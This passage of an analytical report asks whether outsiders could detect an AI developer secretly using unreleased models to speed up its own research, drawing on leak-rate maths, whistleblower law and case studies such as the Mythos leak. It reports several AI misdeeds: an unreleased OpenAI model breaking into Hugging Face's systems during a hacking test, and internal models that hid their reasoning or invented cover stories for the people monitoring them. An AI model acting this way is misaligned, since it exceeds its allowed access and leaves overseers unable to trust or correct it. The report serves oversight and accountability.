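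Other assumptions give very different answers. In April, Anthropic estimated that AI would have to make its staff roughly 40 times as productive to double the pace of overall progress. Greenblatt estimated that making staff 4 times as productive would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. If the same power law holds slightly beyond that point, staff would have to be nearly 6 times as productive to double the pace. Even an outsider who was certain that AI had doubled the pace of progress would therefore not know whether it had made researchers 6 or 40 times as productive.

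### What Anthropic kept out of the public versions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in training methods and details of possible bottlenecks. According to Cotra, METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are also missing. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and say where they relied on redacted material.

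Anthropic told METR that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. His defence is plausible, because a precise description of what has made research faster would be very useful to a competitor. For the same reason, developers will usually have a particularly strong incentive to withhold the most convincing evidence of acceleration.

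Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a smaller but more revealing example, because METR read both the public and private versions. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

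The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic made 2 a threshold. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, as Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold when its overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In the stock market filing discussed earlier, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

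Part of the disagreement may come from different baselines. Benzinga (2026) described the August claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, while METR's headline figure is a comparison with an earlier period. If the pace is now 2 times the earlier pace and would have been 1.2 times without AI, then AI has made research about 1.67 times as fast, and "not yet by a factor of 2" is true. But that doesn't explain why the public version left out the company's own view that it might have passed 2, an omission that would have left anyone who read only that version more confident than Anthropic was.

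### How much could an outsider have worked out?

A careful reader of public documents could have found some of this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the estimate from an earlier Anthropic system card as about 1.7 times, rising to about 1.9 when the newer internal models are added. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone also fit another explanation, in which Mythos was a single step up and the pace was the same before and after it. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. METR was less definite, saying that the unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible.

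| Question | With public data | With METR's access |
|---|---|---|
| Has progress sped up? | Probably, by about 1.7 times | Probably, by about 2 times |
| Is it a step or a lasting change? | Either fits | A lasting change is more plausible |
| Could training compute explain it? | Yes | No |
| How much is due to AI? | Little to go on except the company's statements | Perhaps 80% |

The 1.7 in the first row isn't really independent evidence, because it comes from scores that Anthropic calculated and chose to publish. A developer with something to hide could stop publishing such scores, and outsiders would then have only tests of its released models.

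Well-informed people who had thought about the question for years, using mostly public evidence, also guessed too low. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

Outsiders can assess a model more reliably once it is released. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found the evidence inadequate to show that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no", for example. METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because it had tested the model itself and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. Both checks require that outsiders can use the model.

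Anthropic seems to agree that model scores are not enough. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies track how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate computing power. The first measure addresses hidden use far more directly than an index of model scores can, but only the developer can supply the figures.

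### Results that no public model could produce

Outsiders can learn more from a single achievement than from a trend. If a developer publishes a result that no released model can match, they can infer that the developer has something better without eight months of scores.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had gone unproven since 1859. Its proof would have been a strong sign of a hidden model even if nobody had reported that it came from an unreleased Claude, because people had presumably tried the public models on the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hundreds of solutions that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce suggest a general improvement, whereas a single famous proof could be a lucky attempt.

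Such results may come from a public model, which a company can run for far longer, and with more copies, than its customers can afford. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that the company can use something like 10,000 times as much computing power. An expert may also have supplied the crucial ideas. The best check is to give a released model the same problem with a very large computing budget and see whether it succeeds. Testers need a model trained before the solution came out, since a newer one may have memorised it, as happened in Epoch AI's test of AI research.

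A mathematical proof is also indirect evidence about AI research. A model can make progress in mathematics by thinking alone, and mathematicians can check its argument line by line. AI research needs experiments, and somebody has to judge which ones are worth the computing power. A model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis is probably useful to the people building its successor, but the proof doesn't show how much of their work the model does.

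The strongest evidence would be an achievement in AI research itself, such as a training method that human researchers were unlikely to have found. But a developer would rarely publish such a method, because it is worth most when nobody else has it. Developers have more reason to publish mathematical proofs, which bring prestige without helping rivals, but a company that wanted to hide its model could withhold those too. In the cases known so far, outsiders learned that the model was unreleased because somebody told them, so these were disclosures more than detections.

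### The developer chooses what to release

The index has the same problem. Outsiders measure the models a developer releases, and the developer can hold back the ones that would show the change.

Suppose a developer's internal models have gone from gaining 1 point a month to gaining 2. If the developer always releases them after three months, the public sees the faster pace three months late. But if it holds each new model longer than the last, so that the delay grows by half a month every month, the public index keeps rising at 1 point a month. After a year, the delay has grown by six months and the internal models' lead over the public ones has grown by 12 points, more than half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

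Release delays can hide faster research even when a developer isn't trying to deceive anyone. Stronger models may need longer safety tests, so a careful developer might delay releases longer just as its research was speeding up. Outsiders can't tell longer delays from slower research using release dates alone. If they know when staff first got each model, they can correct for the delays, as METR did. The chart of code output in Anthropic's June account of AI-assisted research gives one such date, marking when Mythos Preview became available internally separately from when it was released.

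The developer could also release a weaker version, or keep a specialised research model for itself. If Anthropic had released Model 2, for example, the slope of its index would barely have changed, because the model's large lead was in research work.

Competition limits how long a developer can do this. It loses customers if its public models fall behind, so it has to release something at least as good as its rivals' products, but not much better. A developer with a large hidden lead could improve its public models only as fast as its rivals improved theirs, and the slope of its public scores would then reflect its rivals' progress. If several developers sped up together, each would have to release stronger models to keep its customers, and the public index would eventually rise faster.

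## Would employees, leaks or accidents reveal it?

In 2026 outsiders learned of unreleased models in three ways that no developer had planned. A badly configured website exposed one of Anthropic's models, an unreleased OpenAI model hacked another company, and employees talked to a reporter. These incidents revealed very little about how much AI research the models were doing.

### The Mythos leak

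On 26 March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. They included a draft blog post announcing Claude Mythos, which the company called "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). In the draft, Anthropic said Mythos scored much higher than Claude Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, and warned that models like it would help hackers more than defenders. The other files were mostly old images and logos, along with plans for a retreat for European chief executives.

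Anthropic accidentally exposed details of an unreleased model. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that the company's web publishing software made every uploaded file public unless someone changed a setting. Staff apparently forgot to change it for some files. Two security researchers, one at LayerX Security and one at the University of Cambridge, found the material. After Fortune contacted Anthropic, the company closed public access to the files, blamed "human error" and confirmed that it was testing a new model.

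By then Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for 30 days, so the model's existence was secret for about a month of the six weeks before the official announcement on 7 April.

The leaked draft was in Anthropic's publishing software because the company was preparing to announce Mythos on its website, so the leak doesn't show that a developer would fail to hide a model it never meant to release. A developer with no launch planned would have no such draft, but it would still have code, test results and internal messages, which companies also leak by accident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reported that Anthropic accidentally released that code only days after the Mythos leak. Apple once revealed the names of new iPhones through a file on its own website, and Google has left internal documents at public addresses. Nolan adds that AI coding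 tools make it much easier to search for exposed files, so outsiders may find such mistakes sooner than they used to.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found the July 2026 break-in before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

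| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | OpenAI's models break into parts of Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent attacked it, but doesn't know which model was behind it |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to strange behaviour in its own systems |
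| 20 | OpenAI connects the two incidents and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events but couldn't identify the model. It suggested that the attacker had used either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a freely downloadable one, and didn't mention the possibility of an unreleased model. So even a technically skilled victim with detailed records of a hidden model's actions didn't recognise that it was unreleased.

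OpenAI itself told the public that its models were behind the breach, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI probably couldn't have stayed silent for long, because Hugging Face had found the name of an internal OpenAI server during its investigation. But the server name would have led investigators to the company and not necessarily to the model, since OpenAI could have blamed GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part.

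On 29 July, Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI hard to explain what had happened. In its later technical report, OpenAI wrote that the model mainly responsible was a research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. It had never intended to release the model, and only a few staff used it for research. OpenAI also disclosed that a second internal model, from the same family as its forthcoming Astra, had misbehaved inside the company's network.

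This is more than the Mythos leak revealed about how much the model was used, but outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for the "small number". Such accidents should also become more likely as a developer uses a hidden model more, since each additional agent could go wrong where outsiders can see it.

### What the unnamed sources added

The Axios report of 24 November had more than two dozen sources, some outside the companies. Mills writes that the sources described rapid advances in several fields, including AI research. They also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or made up a cover story for the people monitoring them. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, which gave them a reason to speak up.

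| Case | Existence | Capability | Extent of research use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos leak | Confirmed by Anthropic the same day | Anthropic's own claims in a draft | Nothing |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Confirmed by OpenAI after five days | Proven skill at hacking | "A small number" of staff, according to OpenAI |
| Axios report | Not denied by either company | "Far more powerful" than public models | Nothing specific |

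Two dozen people could presumably have supplied some figures, such as a test score or the share of experiments that AI runs. They may have held back because so few people know these figures that publishing one could identify the source. If so, leaks will tend to be least informative about the extent of AI use, which is the hardest thing to learn by other means.

### The arithmetic of keeping a secret

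Suppose that each person who knows a secret reveals it at an average rate of λ times a year, independently of everyone else. *N* insiders then produce λ*N* leaks a year on average. The chance of no leak in *t* years is e^(−λ*Nt*), so the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−λ*Nt*)

The table uses an invented λ of 0.005, which means that about one insider in 200 talks in a given year.

| Insiders | Chance of a leak in 6 weeks | In 3 months | In a year | Time until a leak is as likely as not |
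|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 2% | 9.5% | 6.9 years |
| 200 | 11% | 22% | 63% | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 44% | 71% | 99% | 7 weeks |

A developer can therefore protect a secret by telling fewer people, which becomes easier if AI workers replace some of the insiders, or by needing to keep it for less time. A thousand people would have a better than even chance of keeping the secret for six weeks, but would almost certainly reveal it within a year.

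Some accidents, such as a badly configured server, don't depend on how many people know the secret. If a company has a revealing accident of this kind once every ten years on average, that adds 0.1 to λ*N. This makes almost no difference with 1,000 insiders, but with 20 it raises the chance of exposure within a year from 9.5% to 18%, because accidents are then as likely to reveal the secret as all 20 insiders combined.

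### Grimes's estimate and its critics

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate the leak rate from three real secrets that were eventually exposed. He assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would have been exposed long ago.

| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Estimated rate per person per year |
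|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 |
| Unreliable forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

The estimate uses the lowest exposure rate, which favors conspirators. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure. At the FBI's rate, which is 60 times higher, only about 40 could.

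Under the simple formula, the chance that 1,000 insiders expose a secret within a year is 0.4% at Grimes's lowest rate, 22% at his highest and 99% if λ is 0.005.

The headcounts are the weakest part of the estimate. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, Robbins (2017) objects that Grimes counted the whole National Security Agency, including janitors, when perhaps only hundreds or tens of people knew about PRISM. If 300 people knew, the estimated rate would be 100 times higher. Grimes deliberately chose high headcounts to get a lower limit on the rate. A lower limit is enough for an argument against conspiracy theories, but judging whether an AI developer's secret will last requires a realistic rate.

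Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that the true rate of exposure may be lower, because Grimes could only study secrets that came out and nobody can count the ones that didn't. Grimes accepts that this bias is possible but thinks his inflated headcounts more than offset it. Hagen also doubts that three such different cases have a common rate. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, published their results in medical journals.

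The philosopher M Dentith, whom Hagen cites, points out that the people who exposed these secrets had not taken part in the wrongdoing. Hagen replies that they still worked for the institutions involved. For an AI developer, this suggests that *N* should include both the team that uses the hidden model and colleagues who might discover it by accident, such as those who maintain its servers.

Grimes's model also has two mathematical errors. When it allows for conspirators dying over time, the total chance that the secret has come out eventually falls, which is impossible. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), Richard Tol noted that statisticians had published suitable methods in 1972 for risks that change over time. The formula also uses the chance of at least one leak in a year when it should use the average number of leaks. Because that chance can't exceed 1, the model never gives more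 than a 63% probability of exposure in the first year, even with a million conspirators. Neither error matters much at the very low rates Grimes used, but the second would reduce the 99% in the example above to 63%.

Hagen's most relevant point for AI, taken from the philosopher David Coady, is that a conspiracy can succeed even if it is later exposed, because it only has to stay secret until the conspirators have what they want. A developer that used a hidden model to get a decisive lead in six months would lose little if a former employee described the project in a book three years later.

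### Why the rate at an AI developer is unknown

No known case shows how long a leading AI company could hide a model if it tried hard. Anthropic was about to announce Mythos, and many of the Axios sources described something that large numbers of their colleagues already knew. If 25 out of 5,000 insiders talked to reporters in a year, λ, the yearly chance that a given insider talks, would be 0.005. But one persistent journalist can find many sources, and people talk more freely once others have done so, which violates the assumption that insiders act independently.

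The month before the Mythos leak is weak evidence that the rate isn't much higher than that. Suppose 3,000 employees knew about the model and none told the press in those 30 days. The probability of this would be 29% if λ were 0.005, but under 1% if it were 0.02. But employees can more easily keep quiet about a product their company will announce in a few weeks than about something they think the public has a right to know.

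Tight security would change λ, but it isn't obvious in which direction. A developer could choose its most loyal staff for the project, compartmentalise their work, have AI read every internal message for signs of disloyalty, and convince employees that any leaker would be caught. These measures should reduce gossip and carelessness. But they might also persuade a worried researcher that the company had something terrible to hide and that complaining to a manager would be pointless. Intelligence agencies screen and monitor their employees closely, yet Edward Snowden, a contractor, still leaked the PRISM documents.

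Whether employees speak out probably also depends on what the model is doing. Few would risk their careers to reveal that their company has a better coding assistant than the one it sells, but more would if they thought the model was deceiving its developers.

### Would anyone believe a warning?

A researcher might post online that AI now does most of the research at her company. She may be telling the truth, but AI companies and their employees often make dramatic claims. If such posts appeared at half of the companies that were hiding a model and a quarter of those that weren't, the likelihood ratio would be only 2, no better than for the late release in the earlier example. A developer could weaken the signal further by letting false rumours circulate, so that the true one attracted no attention.

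Sincere insiders can also be wrong. In their first weeks with Mythos Preview, some Anthropic staff claimed that it had made major research contributions by itself. When the company investigated, the claims didn't hold up. An employee who had taken such a claim to the press in those weeks would have overstated the model's abilities in good faith.

People can ignore accurate warnings for years. According to Grimes, Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's forensic failures, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. Hagen gives examples of apparent confessions to famous crimes that never changed the official account, partly because false confessions are common. The leak formula gives the chance that somebody talks, which is higher than the chance that anyone acts on what they say.

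Leaked documents are harder to dismiss. The Mythos draft had headings and a publication date, and two experts could retrieve it from Anthropic's own systems, so it was unlikely to be a forgery. Anthropic confirmed within hours that the model existed. A screenshot of an internal message proves little, because anyone can fake one.

A whistleblower's best evidence that a hidden model was doing a lot of research might be logs of it designing and running experiments over several weeks, together with the resulting code and records of how much computing power it used. An outside expert could check whether the methods worked and whether a public model could have produced them. Managers' internal emails about the results would help show that the logs weren't a selection of lucky successes. Confirmation from people in different teams would also help if they had seen the work themselves.

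But more convincing evidence is also riskier for a whistleblower to take. A company would call logs and training methods trade secrets, and in a small secret team it would be easy to work out who had copied them.

### What the law protects in late 2026

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who tell the government or somebody senior at the company about what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking. It doesn't protect them for reporting a danger that breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law also excludes contractors, who do a lot of the safety testing at AI companies.

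SB 53, the state's 2025 law on advanced AI, goes further for some employees. Under the text published by FindLaw, they can report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. These employees can also report violations of SB 53's rules for AI developers. Those rules require some reporting on internal use, so hiding a model may itself be a violation.

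California's protection for reporting dangers covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that kills or injures somebody, according to Tech Policy Press. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*). An engineer who uses a hidden model to generate training data probably isn't covered. Early drafts of the law covered many more people, including contractors, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the protections are inadequate as written, but that California could improve them a good deal by how it interprets the law.

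According to the California Legislature's summary, SB 53 also requires large developers to set up a channel for anonymous internal reports, and employees need only believe in good faith that there is a danger or a violation to use it. This might help if senior managers didn't know what a research team was doing, but it would be of little use if they had ordered the secrecy.

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, former staff and, in limited circumstances, people who go to the press. It covers acts that defeat the purpose of the rules as well as plainly illegal ones, which could matter if a developer used a loophole to hide a model. But European law might not stop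 an American employer from firing a researcher in San Francisco who used the channel.

US federal law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, which now matters for Anthropic. An employee could use this protection if the company had misled investors about a hidden model, but not if it had only kept quiet about a model it had no duty to disclose. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, was broader. It covered contractors as well as employees and protected reports that a company had failed to deal with a substantial and specific danger from AI, whether or not the company had broken a law.

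| Protection | Who can use it | Does it cover hidden use that breaks no law? |
|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | No |
| SB 53 | Staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Only if it poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger |
| EU whistleblower law | Employees, contractors and former staff | Only if it defeats the purpose of EU rules |
| US securities law | Mainly employees of listed companies | No |
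| Grassley's bill, as introduced | Employees and contractors | Only if it poses a substantial and specific danger |

When none of these protections applies, employees are usually bound by a confidentiality agreement. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the demand after press reports, but agreements to protect trade secrets remain standard. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to block the disclosures it protects, and federal law lets people give trade secrets to officials in confidence to report a suspected violation of the law. Neither law protects someone who reveals a model that the company is keeping secret lawfully and, as far as anyone can tell, safely.

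The California and federal protections also mainly cover people who go to officials or their own managers. They would do little for an employee who went to Axios, even though the press has told the public far more about unreleased models than any official whistleblower channel has. Employees who talk to reporters rely mostly on anonymity, which is much harder to keep on a team of 20 than in a company of thousands.

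## How much do weak signs prove when taken together?

Even without a leaked document, an outsider may notice a late release, a fall in research hiring, and more computing than the developer would need to serve its customers. Each of these signs proves little by itself, but together they can prove more if they are independent of one another.

Suppose an outsider starts by giving a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that a developer is seriously concealing its internal use of AI. Each independent sign multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the sign is if the developer is doing this than if it isn't. Three independent signs with a ratio of 2 each multiply the odds by 8, giving 8 to 19, or a probability of about 30%. If all three signs have one common cause, they count as a single sign, and the odds rise only to 2 to 19, or just under 10%. One authentic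 internal document with a ratio of 50 would raise the starting odds to 50 to 19, or about 72%.

These inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows how many developers conceal their internal use or how often the signs appear at developers that don't. The result depends heavily on the starting chance of concealment.

| Starting chance | Three signs, one cause | Three independent signs | One document |
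|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 7% | 34% |
| 5% | just under 10% | 30% | 72% |
| 20% | 33% | 67% | 93% |

The result for three independent signs also depends heavily on the ratios, because multiplying them compounds any error. A starting chance of 5% would rise to 15% if each ratio were 1.5, and to 59% if each were 3. Outsiders can't estimate these ratios well enough to rule out either figure.

The document would have a ratio of 50 if, for example, such documents surfaced at 25% of companies that are hiding a model, and forged or misread ones surfaced at 0.5% of companies that aren't. If forgeries and misreadings were twice as common, the ratio would fall to 25 and the probability that the company is hiding a model would fall to 57%. An outsider who obtains a document should therefore check that it is real before looking for more weak signs.

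### Signs with a common cause

Signs can lose most of their combined value even if they only occasionally share a cause. Suppose that each of the three signs appears at 60% of developers that hide a model and at 30% of those that don't. Suppose also that a large training run goes wrong at one in ten developers in each group. This delays the next release, ties up chips and leads managers to freeze hiring, so all three signs appear at once. At the other developers the signs appear independently, at rates that keep the overall figures for each sign at 60% and 30%.

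All three signs then appear together at about 25% of the developers that hide a model and 11% of those that don't. An innocent explanation that applies to only one company in ten therefore lowers the combined ratio from 8 to 2.3, and the outsider's estimate from 30% to 11%.

Many of the signs covered so far overlap. Residual compute and unexplained spending both measure chips, so they are close to being one sign. Two news stories that rely on the same employee are also one sign. A jump in model scores and a leaked email are closer to independent, unless the jump led a journalist to look for the email.

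Outsiders also have to count the signs that don't appear. With the percentages above, each missing sign multiplies the odds by 40/70, or 0.57. Someone who checks six independent signs and finds three of them should multiply the odds by about 1.5, which raises a probability of 5% to only 7%. If they counted only the three signs they found, they would get 30%.

### Three kinds of concealment

Which signs appear, and who sees them, depends on what the developer is hiding. The table assumes that one insider in 200 talks each year, as in the earlier examples, and that one revealing accident happens every ten years. These rates and the numbers of insiders are invented.

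| What the developer hides | People who could reveal it | Chance of exposure within six months | Outsiders likely to learn first |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much it uses a known model | 50 who have seen company-wide figures | 16% | Invited reviewers |
| A model that many staff use | 1,000 | 92% | Journalists or rivals |
| A model that a very small team uses | 20 | 10% | An intelligence agency, if anyone |

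When a developer understates its use of a known model, there is no secret model to discover. Its staff know that they rely on the model, but few know how much of the company's research it does. A cloud provider might notice that the chips stay busy at night, but this has several innocent explanations. A reviewer who can compare internal figures with public ones has the best chance of detecting the understatement. Because METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, it noticed that the public version understated the acceleration. The public would see better models arriving faster many months later, and would still have to guess how much of the improvement was due to AI.

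If a thousand people use a hidden model, the first sign is likely to be gossip, followed by a news story. Rivals may hear before the public does, because they recruit from the same small group of researchers. An authentic document obtained by a journalist could raise an outsider's estimate from 5% to 72% in a day, and confirmation from the company would settle the matter. Unusual results or a jump in public scores might come later and help show how good the model is. Outsiders would learn last, or not at all, how much research the model does, as happened with Mythos.

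If the secret project had a team of 20, the people most likely to notice something would be colleagues who lost chips to it without being told why. They aren't outsiders, and they may know too little to interest a journalist. The cloud provider would see that the chips were in use, but not what they were being used for. Hiring and publications might not change if the rest of the company carried on as before. The public's first clue could be a surprisingly good model that the developer chose to release after the project ended.

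An intelligence agency could find out sooner by recruiting a team member or stealing the team's messages, but it might not tell anyone. A foreign agency could know before the developer's own government. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a history of spying on the early atomic bomb projects, argues that the Manhattan Project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about preventing espionage. Soviet spies obtained information on plutonium bomb design and uranium enrichment.

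### Would the signs come in time?

Outsiders can't use a sign that takes a year to read to intervene in an acceleration that lasts six months, but it may still help them hold the company to account afterwards.

| Sign | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| Leak, with 1,000 insiders | 7 weeks until it is as likely as not |
| Outside review with the company's help | 12 weeks, judging by METR's work at Anthropic |
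| Quarterly accounts | About 4 months from the start of the quarter |
| Independent estimates of computing capacity | About 5 months after the date they describe |
| Faster improvement in released models | 14 months, in the earlier example |
| Patent applications | 18 months |
| Trade records | From 8 months to more than 3 years |
| Leak, with 20 insiders | 3½ years until it is as likely as not, allowing for accidents |

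The delay for trade records is based on work by C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks. In September 2026 it described 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that traders had diverted to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Such records might help locate a secret data centre, but seldom while its chips were still new.

Some signs, such as a very large building programme, would be visible before any secret acceleration began. But all the leading developers are building, and a sign that every company shows has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

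A bigger speed-up is easier to see, but by less than one might expect. In the earlier example, the old trend rose 1 index point a month, and a change of pace stood out once the new trend was 8 points above it. Training and holding the next model added six months to the delay.

| New pace | Months until outsiders notice | Progress by then, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old | 14 | 28 |
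| 3 times | 10 | 30 |
| 5 times | 8 | 40 |

Outsiders would notice the fastest acceleration soonest, but the developer would have made the most progress by then. When acceleration is fast, most of the delay in detecting it comes from the six months between having a better method and selling a model made with it, which better statistics can't shorten.

The delays also limit what outsiders can combine. Six months into a secret project with 20 insiders, outsiders would probably have one set of quarterly accounts and perhaps a new estimate of computing capacity. Both are evidence about chips, so they count as little more than one sign. Even if that sign had a ratio of 2, it would leave the estimate just under 10%. Investigating the company and persuading anyone to act would take more time. Soviet leaders took almost a year to act on the British report about the atomic bomb, even though that report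 was much better evidence than outsiders would have here.

### Two secrets that lasted

Governments have kept large and important research secret for much longer than six months. Outsiders badly misjudged both of the cases below, which differ in almost every other respect.

| | Biopreparat | Public-key cryptography at GCHQ |
|---|---|---|
| What was secret | Soviet development of biological weapons | A new way to send coded messages |
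| People involved | 30,000 to 40,000 | A few inventors and their cleared colleagues |
| Physical traces | Research institutes and factories | Almost none |
| Duration | 15 years before a senior scientist defected | 27 years before the agency announced it |
| What outsiders believed | That the programme was about a tenth of its real size | That American academics had the idea first |

The Soviet government set up Biopreparat in April 1974, two years after signing a treaty that banned biological weapons. The network passed for a civilian drugs and vaccines business, and some of its factories could make ordinary products as well as weapons.

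Western governments had reasons for suspicion. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The site belonged to the same weapons effort, although Biopreparat didn't run it. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Animals catch anthrax naturally, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible, so the outbreak remained an ambiguous sign for years.

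Vladimir Pasechnik, who had worked in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed that it was ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. A second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, who had been Biopreparat's second-in-command, confirmed this in 1992. These two well-placed witnesses revealed more about the programme's size than indirect evidence had in a decade, as the calculation with one strong document would suggest. The agencies had known that something existed but had been wrong about its extent, and outsiders are in much the same position with AI developers today.

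We can also check the invented leak rate of one per 200 insiders a year against Biopreparat. If 35,000 people worked there for 15 years before Pasechnik defected, that is 525,000 person-years, and there should have been about 2,600 leaks at the invented rate. One decisive leak in that time is a rate of 0.0000019 per insider per year, about half the lowest rate that Grimes estimated from three American secrets. At Biopreparat's rate, 1,000 insiders at an AI company would have a 0.2% chance of exposing a secret within a year.

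That figure is certainly too low for a company in San Francisco. The workforce grew over time, many employees probably didn't know what their work was for, and Soviet citizens could neither leave freely nor talk to an independent press. But the figure shows that the chance of exposure depends heavily on the institution. Outsiders can assume that thousands of people can't keep a secret only if those people work somewhere fairly open.

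The British case is closer to a hidden training method. Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed that this wasn't necessary in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon after. The discovery needed no factory or unusual equipment, and the essential mathematics fitted on a few pages.

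American academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977, unaware of the earlier work. One of them, Whitfield Diffie, later heard a rumour and went to see Ellis, but learned very little. GCHQ revealed the work in December 1997, a month after Ellis died. Secrecy had therefore preserved the agency's lead for only a few years, but had hidden it for decades. An AI developer's rivals could likewise develop its secret method independently and never discover that they had been behind.

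Both programmes are known because somebody eventually revealed them. As with Grimes's cases, the record leaves out secrets that nobody has exposed. For physical goods, analysts can sometimes estimate how much is missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and press investigations that smugglers had taken chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate of the true total was 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The documented cases might be nearly all of the smuggling or less than a fifth of it. Secret research leaves no missing goods to count, so nobody can make a similar estimate for it.

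### Published estimates for covert AI projects

Intelligence agencies don't publish their success rates, and most public estimates concern how large a data centre somebody could hide, not whether an agency would discover a secret project. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared the visible features of data centres of different sizes in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study for the Existential Risk Observatory. They conclude that outsiders can detect most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 megawatts) if the owners don't try to conceal them.

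Their main evidence is a computer program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Large sites stand out because of their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but may need a row of cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

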